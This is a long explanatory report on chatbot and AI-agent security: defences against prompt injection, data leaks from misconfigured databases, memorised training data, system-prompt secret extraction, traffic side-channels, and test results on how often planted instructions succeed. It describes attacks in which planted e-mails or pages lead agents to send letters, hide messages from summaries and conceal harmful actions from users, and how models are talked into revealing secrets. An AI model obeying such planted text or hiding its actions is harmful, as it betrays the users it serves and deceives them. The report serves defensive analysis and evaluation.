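Ideally, an e-mail like the one in OpenAI's demonstration would have to get past several safeguards, the first of which is training. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds urgent or official. This training can fail when an attack differs too much from the training examples, or when a stranger's text looks like a normal part of the user's task.

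Anthropic filters all untrusted material that enters Claude's context, using classifiers that look for hidden text, altered images and misleading buttons. A match changes how Claude behaves. Such filters are weaker against plausible lies. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Shadwell and Spânu write that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away secrets or access. A false message about a new personnel procedure may contain nothing odd, and a filter usually lacks the information about the company's procedures that it would need to detect the lie.

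Shadwell and Spânu therefore want to limit the damage when an attack persuades the model. They compare the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and the worker to sometimes believe them, so the company's software caps refunds. Shadwell and Spânu look for combinations of a "source", any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a stranger's web page is a source, and sending information to a third party is a sink.

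ChatGPT's Safe Url check detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to find another way. Such a check does little when the harm doesn't involve a leak, as with the resignation letter, which contained no secret and went to the user's own employer.

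Asking users to confirm actions covers more kinds of harm. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before they send an e-mail or complete a purchase. An unexpected request to approve sending a resignation letter would alert almost anyone who read it. As with CaMeL, though, people who get too many such requests may stop reading them.

### What Lockdown Mode was designed to do

For users who can't accept the remaining risk, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features a data thief could use. It became available to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts from June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and most people don't need it.

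The mode targets the last stage of a data theft, when the data is sent to the attacker. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, because a request for a live page could carry information to an attacker. Agent mode and deep research, which carries out long investigations across many sources, are disabled. ChatGPT also can't download files, and the code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't connect to the network. These limits are deterministic, so they apply regardless of what the model has read.

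The protection is narrow, as OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* shows, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data will escape. Planted text in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Memory and file uploads work as before, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In large organisations, administrators choose which connected apps stay available, and a poor choice can let data escape again. OpenAI advises them not to let an app make changes that an attacker might be able to see.

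Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on the judgement of an AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI comes close to agreeing. It now labels certain network features "Elevated Risk" because it believes the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address their risks, and it plans to remove each label once it judges that they do.

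OpenAI's Lockdown Mode in effect gives the company's most cautious customers the fixed limits that the NCSC prefers. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on its combined layers of defence being good enough.

### When two layers multiply

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 e-mails with planted instructions. The model's training defeats 900 of them. A check on outgoing actions also stops 90% of attacks. If the two fail independently, the check stops 90 of the remaining 100 e-mails and only 10 succeed. Each layer lets through one attack in ten, but together they let through one in a hundred:

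chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The calculation is correct only if an e-mail that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the check. Suppose instead that the check is a second language model with similar training. The same persuasive stories may fool both. The check might still miss 100 of the 1,000 e-mails overall, but 80 of those could be among the 100 that fooled the first model. Then 80 attacks succeed, eight times as many as before. The general formula is:

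chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

In this example, the last term has risen from 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody would notice by testing the layers separately, because each still stops 90% of attacks. An attacker who can try repeatedly will also look for the 80 stories that work and stop sending the others.

Anthropic's tests of its browser extension show that the protection added by the second layer can vary widely. Against an attacker that adapted its attempts, the original safeguards cut the attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 by only about a twentieth, from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones cut it by more than four-fifths, to 1.4%.

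Layers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Persuasive wording may fool both a model and a classifier, but it has no effect on a rule that blocks all live web requests. Such a rule can still have gaps, and Brinsa's *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (2026) reports that Check Point Research found one in Lockdown Mode. Placing layers at different points in an attack also helps. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, so barriers along the way can still stop an attacker who has completed one step. That passage concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a planted e-mail that must get past the model, trigger an action and get data out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls this approach "defense in depth" and presents it as company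 policy from research to public release.

### Who grades the test, and who has to watch

Some security researchers think this effort doesn't address the main problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic. He wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. His point about obvious failures now looks weak, since GPT-Red has found attacks that were far from obvious. His point about the underlying dynamic still holds, because training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't reduce what the model could do if it obeyed.

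A developer's figures also deserve some suspicion when the developer wrote the test. OpenAI built GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks and then reported how well GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

OpenAI can reply that some of its tests are harsher than real life. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of the public contest, it could practise on the model first, and the safeguards outside the model were switched off. OpenAI can also reply that GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks it used from the contest, but this is weaker evidence because those attacks were aimed at older models, and a new model should do well against old attacks. *Understanding prompt injections* says that OpenAI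 also pays outsiders who report new weaknesses, and Anthropic enters its models in external contests. These arrangements reduce the conflict of interest, but the most convincing evidence would come from outsiders who design new attacks on the current product and publish the results whatever they are.

The Decoder objects to the comparison with scams. People fall for scams through inattention or misplaced trust, and training can make them more careful. Prompt injection exploits a technical weakness that only the developer can fix, so the comparison risks shifting responsibility to users. OpenAI does advise users to stay logged out where possible, give the agent specific instructions and check every request for confirmation. The company presents this advice as an addition to its own safeguards and says that it won't prevent every attack. Shadwell and Spânu also place much of the responsibility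 on the builders of agents, who they say should give agents the same controls that a human worker in that position would have.

Even so, most of the advice would not have helped in OpenAI's own demonstration. The user had asked specifically for an out-of-office reply, and the agent had to be logged in to read the inbox. Only a confirmation request could have stopped the letter, if the agent made one and the user read it.

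## The view that ordinary faults around the model do most of the harm

In the largest known leaks of chatbot conversations, companies left databases open to the internet, protected accounts with guessable passwords and stored conversations they had no need to keep. None of these leaks required prompt injection. Some security researchers therefore think basic maintenance deserves more attention than whether a model can tell instructions from data.

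Wiz, a cloud security company, took this position in January 2025 after finding an open database at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its post argued that while people worry about futuristic threats, "the real dangers often come from basic risks". Gal Nagli, the researcher behind the post, said his team had checked DeepSeek's security because so many people were suddenly using its models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. Wiz has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells protection against basic risks.

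In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned about employees typing personal data into chatbots. Several organisations had reported data breaches caused this way, including one in which someone at a medical practice had entered patients' records. None of these breaches involved an attacker, though the authority didn't claim that such mistakes outnumber other causes.

### Other people's chat titles

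ChatGPT's first well-known leak, on 20 March 2023, came from a bug in ordinary software. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history, and may also have seen the first message of a new conversation.

OpenAI keeps account information in a fast temporary store so that it doesn't have to query its main database for every request. Its servers reach the store through shared connections, which return answers in the order the requests were sent. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection and could be returned for the next request. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the answer had the right format and a user received someone else's data.

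The bug was in a free software library, but a change OpenAI made that morning caused many more canceled requests. During a nine-hour window, some users could also have seen the names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI gave no figure for exposed chat titles, and it believed that very few people's data had actually reached someone else. It took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that returned data belongs to the user who requested it. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of the month.

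The language model played no part in this. The same bug could have affected an online shop, although a list of someone's past orders usually reveals less than a list of what they have asked a chatbot.

### Open databases and a bad password

DeepSeek's database had no password. The security firm Wiz found it within minutes and could have taken full control of it. The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. Such logs also record the system's routine operations, so the number of entries is not a count of conversations. The entries included chat history in plain text and secret keys, which are passwords that programs use to reach other services. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure on 31 January.

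In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry used the password "123456" to log in to an old test account on McHire, a site where a chatbot called Olivia interviews applicants for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. A second fault then let them open other applicants' chats. The system held about 64 million records, with names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, though one person can have several records. Carroll and Curry looked at only a few. They reported the faults on 30 June, and Paradox.ai, the company that makes Olivia, fixed them within a day. Paradox said that nobody else had used the account.

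The largest count is from Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that offers a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher who goes by Harry found that almost anyone could get into the app's storage on Google's Firebase platform as an authorised user. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

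Those totals are Harry's own. They imply about 12 messages per user, close enough to be plausible given the sample he extracted and analysed, which held a million messages from 60,000 users, or about 17 each. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that he told Codeway, the app's Turkish owner, on 20 January 2026 and that the company fixed the fault within hours. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) notes that people who used Codeway's other apps were also affected.

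404 Media had earlier described how researchers scanning for exposed Firebase credentials got into Chattr, a hiring chatbot for fast-food chains, where they could apparently accept or reject applicants. In August 2024 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 346,381 unprotected files at WotNot, an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots. The files included passports and medical records, according to *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024). Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* quotes WotNot's explanation that it had changed the storage settings for a particular use and failed to check who could then get in.

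Children's conversations have leaked in the same way. In January 2026, researchers discovered that anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 chat logs from Bondu's AI toys, and the company has since fixed the flaw, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

In October 2026, Cybernews found another open data store at 302.ai, a service that resells access to many AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports 17.6 million files, while the headline of Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher number. This exposure sounds worse than Chat & Ask AI's in one respect but much milder in another, since only about 144,000 of the files were chat logs.

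These figures measure what a stranger could have read. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied the 302.ai files, and apparently only two well-meaning researchers saw the McDonald's records. Researchers can also find such cases easily, because anyone can scan the internet for open databases, whereas a successful prompt injection leaves outsiders much less to find. The record is therefore good evidence that ordinary faults have exposed the most conversations, but weaker evidence that they have done the most harm.

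### Conversations that people published by accident

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could tick a box that made it discoverable by search engines. Many evidently didn't realise what this meant. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search had found nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some about mental health or personal relationships. OpenAI removed the option within about a day, calling it a short-lived experiment, and worked to get the pages out of search results.

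The problem was worse with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Unlike ChatGPT, which had users tick a box, Grok did not ask or warn users before its share button created a public page that search engines could list. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations.

Some operators pass conversations on deliberately, or at least without much thought. Many chatbot websites include scripts from advertising and analytics companies, as shop and newspaper sites do. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 such sites, monitoring the browser to link each data transfer to the user action that triggered it. It found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Many also sent users' e-mail addresses, which lets a tracker attach a name to the conversation.

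### The autumn of 2026

Criminals stole data in the largest cases of late 2026, mostly by attacking companies that chatbot users have never heard of. Fireworks AI, for example, runs openly available models for more than 10,000 business customers. It discovered a break-in on 6 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the thieves took billing information and the secret keys of a limited number of customers. On 23 October attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and a day later they used that access to reach Fireworks again.

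One of Fireworks' customers was Notion, whose note-taking software includes an AI assistant. Notion had sent conversations to Fireworks for sorting, as part of a feature that shows businesses how they use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told the company on 2 November that the thieves had seen some Notion data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customers' data might also be involved, and on 9 November Notion wrote to those affected, 16 days after the second break-in.

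The stolen transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and the great majority had no label showing who wrote them. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Notion learned only during the investigation that Fireworks had kept data. A week later, Notion reported that access keys for other companies' services had also been exposed (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*).

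In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work at Wiz, count Fireworks among at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October. Most of these companies supply infrastructure for AI products and don't run chatbots themselves. The attacks had no single flaw in common, but three of the companies blamed stolen credentials, and the public reports describe intruders searching for stored keys, especially keys that give access to AI models. Three companies saw signs that the attackers had used swarms of AI agents, which would mean that AI is helping attackers exploit old mistakes faster.

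The thieves want the keys because they can resell access to expensive models and leave the owner to pay. Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys that somebody tested within 30 minutes of the reported theft. The thieves later used one of them to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. These are among the few losses in this area measured in money.

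### Why the same mistakes hurt more

People tell chatbots things they would be unlikely to put in a web form. In the Chat & Ask AI messages, 404 Media found users asking about suicide and making drugs. Bekos and colleagues contrast this with search engines, where queries are usually short. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce might describe the marriage, the money and the children, then return every evening for a month. Each user's file at Chat & Ask AI held their complete chat history, with the time of every chat, so a single intrusion could expose all of it.

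Staff also paste their employers' secrets into chats. In the spring of 2023, Samsung employees reportedly gave ChatGPT confidential source code and the contents of a meeting, and the company soon banned such tools on its devices. The chatbot's provider could misuse this text, and suppliers further down the line are a risk too. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake login details that would raise an alarm if anyone used them. Strangers visited some of the addresses and used the login details, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos attributes this partly to break-ins at providers and partly to companies in AI marketplaces reading customers' prompts without permission. After the Fireworks theft, Notion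 told affected customers to replace any passwords and keys they had pasted into its assistant.

A stolen ChatGPT login used to give the thief access to some old conversations. Now it may also give access to the owner's mailbox and files, if the owner has connected them. *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers found logins for AI services from 80,000 organisations in data that malware had stolen from people's computers. Changing the password may not lock out an intruder who is already logged in.

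Two flaws that OpenAI fixed in the autumn show how much an ordinary bug can now expose. The security company Parameter Labs found that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could let an attacker read all of a user's private chats and act in the user's name. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October 2026 and received $5,000, and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). They had tested it only on their own accounts. The other flaw, in ChatGPT's Mac app, could have let malware already on the computer read chat logs and give commands through ChatGPT. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation found it, and OpenAI acknowledged the fix on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026).

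### When the model has memorised its training data

Some leaks come from the model itself, so better passwords wouldn't stop them. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each next token of the training text more probable. If a passage appears in that text many times, the model may become able to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in November 2023 that ChatGPT could be made to repeat its training data. It rarely did so in normal use, but an odd kind of request made it do so about 150 times as often. For roughly $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained real people's contact details. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they compared the chatbot's output with several terabytes of text from the web and counted only exact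 matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely to occur by chance.

The researchers had told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT began to answer such requests with a warning that they might violate OpenAI's rules. The researchers pointed out that blocking one kind of request doesn't remove the memorised text. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

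For privacy, though, the danger from memorised text so far looks smaller than that of an open database. The passages recovered in 2023 came from text already on the web, and the study didn't show that anyone could retrieve another user's conversation. The danger could grow where a developer trains on users' chats, as several do unless the user objects. A secret that appears in one chat is much less likely to be memorised than a novel with thousands of copies online, but if the model does memorise it, the developer can't easily delete it.

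### Secrets in the system prompt

Operators sometimes put passwords or keys in the system prompt so that the chatbot can use them. Because the model reads the whole prompt, it can also repeat any part of it. Often the only safeguard is another line in the same prompt telling the model not to do so. OWASP warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested the warning broadly in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with strict instructions never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. It succeeded with 296 of the 363 models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies.

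The other 67 models aren't necessarily safe, because 50 were still pending at the end and the researchers had discarded 17. One disclosure was enough to count a model, however many attempts had failed before, so the result doesn't show that eight in ten attempts succeed. The catalogue also includes cheap models and ones built for role-play, which security researchers rarely test. A meaningless code stood in for real data, and a model might treat a real customer's medical record differently.

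Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested defences. They hid three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and let an automated attacker learn from its failures over as many as 500 rounds of ten attempts. All five single defences that relied on models eventually failed, the last in round 277. Several had looked strong in a 25-round test, which is a good reason to distrust short tests. With their normal safety settings on and no added defence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three secrets, though Claude took much longer to do so.

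The most effective defence was a simple filter, ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues found no leaks in 15,000 attempts against it, but they checked for leaks in much the same way, by searching the answers for the exact secrets, so a secret in disguised form could have got past the filter without being counted. They write that every defence relying on the model broke, yet when they combined all the defences except the filter, 5,000 attempts produced only 23 minor leaks and none of the three secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such systems, and they recommend its products.

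Their examples of real damage include Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that leaked 1.5 million access tokens in 2026. They list it among prompt leaks, but Wiz had traced the exposure to a misconfigured database. System prompts do leak often, and outsiders have published those of dozens of products, usually doing little more than embarrassing the operator. The harm depends on what the operator put in the prompt. Putting a password there is also an ordinary fault, because the public can ask the chatbot for it.

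### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of a conversation from anyone watching the network, but not the size and timing of the data packets. Chatbots usually send their answers a few tokens at a time, so the packets form a pattern that depends on the answer.

In November 2025 Jonathan Bar Or and Geoff McDonald of Microsoft published an attack that uses this pattern to guess a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models questions about money laundering, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained a program to tell the encrypted answers apart. They then estimated how well it would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For many of the models, a government or internet provider could use it to identify between 5% and 50% of those conversations without a single false alarm.

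The program can't read the words, and it has to be trained for a particular topic in advance. These limits offer little protection to someone in a country where that topic is a banned protest. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, which obscures the pattern, and Mistral and xAI also added protections. Microsoft believes the attack is no longer a practical risk on its own service. Encryption had worked as intended throughout, so an operator who followed the usual advice would still have been exposed.

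### What ordinary precautions would have stopped

Ordinary security practice would have prevented most of the exposures above, including nearly all the large ones.

| Exposure | Precaution | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, WotNot, Chat & Ask AI, Bondu, 302.ai | Try to open the storage as a stranger before launch and after every change | Prevents the exposure |
| McDonald's hiring chatbot | Delete old test accounts, require strong passwords and check each user's right to each record | Prevents the exposure |
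| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Check that data belongs to the person who requested it | Prevents the exposure, even with the library's bug |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats | Keep shared pages out of search engines | Prevents the listing, but anyone with the link can still read the chat |
| Notion's transcripts at Fireworks | Verify that suppliers delete data | Leaves little to steal |
| Keys in chats and system prompts | Keep them elsewhere and replace them often | Limits what a thief can do |
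| Memorised text | Remove duplicates and personal data before training | Reduces the risk |
| Topics guessed from traffic | Add random padding | Reduces the risk, but few operators knew they needed it |

Most of these precautions are cheap, and several are decades old. The companies that skipped them were often small and growing fast, but they also included OpenAI and McDonald's, which had plenty of money and years of experience online. None of the precautions would help Maria, the museum director whose assistant reads an e-mail from a stranger, because the attacker exploits access she gave the assistant on purpose.

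## How often planted instructions succeed in tests

OpenAI and Anthropic think they can make successful prompt injections rare. Tests give some idea of how rare they already are, but the results vary widely. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic published success rates from 0% to 91% for attacks on one model, Claude Opus 5.

### What a success rate measures

In these tests, an agent has a job to do and an attacker writes part of what it reads. The attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for a summary of urgent e-mails. The attacker, who wrote one of the e-mails, tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

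The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, so it tends to rise as testers allow more attempts. The figures for Opus 5 below come from two reports Anthropic published with new models: the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, and the *System Card* for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September.

| Test of Opus 5 | Published | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
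|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of attacks | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Larger collection of attacks | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Clicking and typing on a screen | July 2026 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 within 200 attempts |
| Coding | July 2026 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Coding, stronger attacker | September 2026 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 within 200 attempts |
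| Coding, stronger attacker, with filters | September 2026 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| Browser, without safeguards | July 2026 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 within 10 attempts |
| Browser, with safeguards | July 2026 | 0% | 0 of 129 within 10 attempts |

Much of the variation in success rates comes from the attacker. A fixed collection contains texts written earlier, often against other models, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the text in response to how the system behaves. Safeguards also affect the rates. In the browser test, "without safeguards" means the bare model, which customers of that product can't use because Anthropic always runs at least its filters there.

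The agent's type of task can matter as much as either. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for an older model, Opus 4.6, showed no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used for the same kind of test in July, so a different result in one scenario would change either figure by about seven percentage points.

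### 464 people and 13 models

The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it, and prizes totaled $40,000. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

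The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. In the results, published in March 2026, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including those that participants reviewed but did not submit to the judges. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

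Requiring the attack to be hidden also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its answer met the conditions for hiding it in only about half of those cases. A careful user might have noticed the attack in the other half, but only after the agent had acted.

Even the best model looks much worse when results are counted by scenario. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout, so participants didn't run out of ideas.

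Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of beating the others, but practising on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a more resistant one. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

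These results partly support both views on whether prompt injection can be solved. Resistance was only weakly linked to general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable as Kimi K2, which scored about the same on a difficult science test. Developers' training methods seem to explain much of the difference, as OpenAI and Anthropic would hope. But some attacks worked on many models, and Dziemian and colleagues, who include employees of both companies, conclude from this that training isn't enough. They want it combined with restrictive designs like those of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

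### Later models

The competition tested models from 2025, and newer ones have done better. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks that people devised for 28 new scenarios, keeping 1,130 that worked on several models. In the July results, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Anthropic's previous Opus model, 4.8, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Attacks succeeded more often against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% and 43.9%, which matters to operators who choose a model by price.

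By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% within 15, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8%, but the test had changed. It included new attacks, and Anthropic now required its filters for dangerous requests to stay on, which sometimes pass a request to an older model. Rates from different editions of a benchmark can't be compared directly.

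The browser results improved even more. The July card reports that, with no safeguards in place, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5. Newer or larger models aren't always safer, though. In the same test, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers more capable overall than Opus 5, and 0.93% on the smaller Sonnet 5.

Anthropic has released several models since. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This is a serious weakness for anyone who pastes a stranger's e-mail into a chat for a summary, and a test limited to web pages and tools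 would miss it. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 had also improved. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6, so the September comparison already covers older models.

### What repeated attempts add up to

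If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Opus 5 in July, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%. The reported rates are lower than the formula predicts, sometimes by a lot:

| Model | One attempt | Predicted for repeated attempts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 3.0% within 15 | 2.0% |
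| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 37.6% within 15 | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, late 2025, older benchmark | 4.7% | 99.2% within 100 | 63% |

The last row uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The gap for Opus 5 is small, and rounding could explain much of it, since a true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and would predict 2.2%. The other two gaps are far too large for rounding to explain.

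The likely explanation is that weaknesses cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose attacks on a model work 14% of the time in 22 out of 100 scenarios and never in the other 78. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%, the same as Sol's. After 15 attempts in each scenario, the attacker will probably have succeeded in about 20 of the 100, which almost exactly matches Sol's reported 20%.

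Anthropic's browser test shows the clustering more directly. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and about 48 of the 1,290 attempts (3.70%) succeeded. All of the successes came in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, roughly 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

An average rate can therefore mislead an operator in either direction. An assistant whose work resembles the 118 scenarios may be at less risk than the 3.70% average, but one whose work resembles the other 11 is unsafe, and an attacker who discovers this has no reason to attack anywhere else.

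### No successes in 129 scenarios

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew the hopeful conclusion in its title. But a test of 129 scenarios can't tell a rate of zero from a small one. If attacks really succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still produce no successes about one time in 20:

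(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower this limit to about 0.23%, but that calculation requires independent attempts, and the 48 successes against the unprotected model show that attempts in the same scenario are not independent.

This limit accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios, so a more skilled attacker could succeed more often than it implies. For the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. None of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with safeguards. Its predecessor, Fable 5, failed once in 1,100 attempts, after a filter had switched the conversation to an older model. The result is encouraging for known attacks, but an attacker who had studied Fable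 5.1 and its safeguards might have found others that worked.

Even low success rates can also produce many successful attacks on the open web. If agents read a million hostile pages once each, a success rate of 0.2% means 2,000 successful attacks, and 3.1% means 31,000. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000. These are averages, and the real number would probably be well above or below them. If the pages all carry the same text and the agents all run on the same model, the text may work on a large share of the agents or on almost none.

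A low success rate protects against some criminals better than others. A criminal who wants one company's files and can send only a few e-mails will probably fail. But one who would be happy with any thousand mailboxes can send the same e-mail to a million people for very little money, although sending so many makes the developer more likely to notice the attack and fix the weakness.

### The stronger attacker

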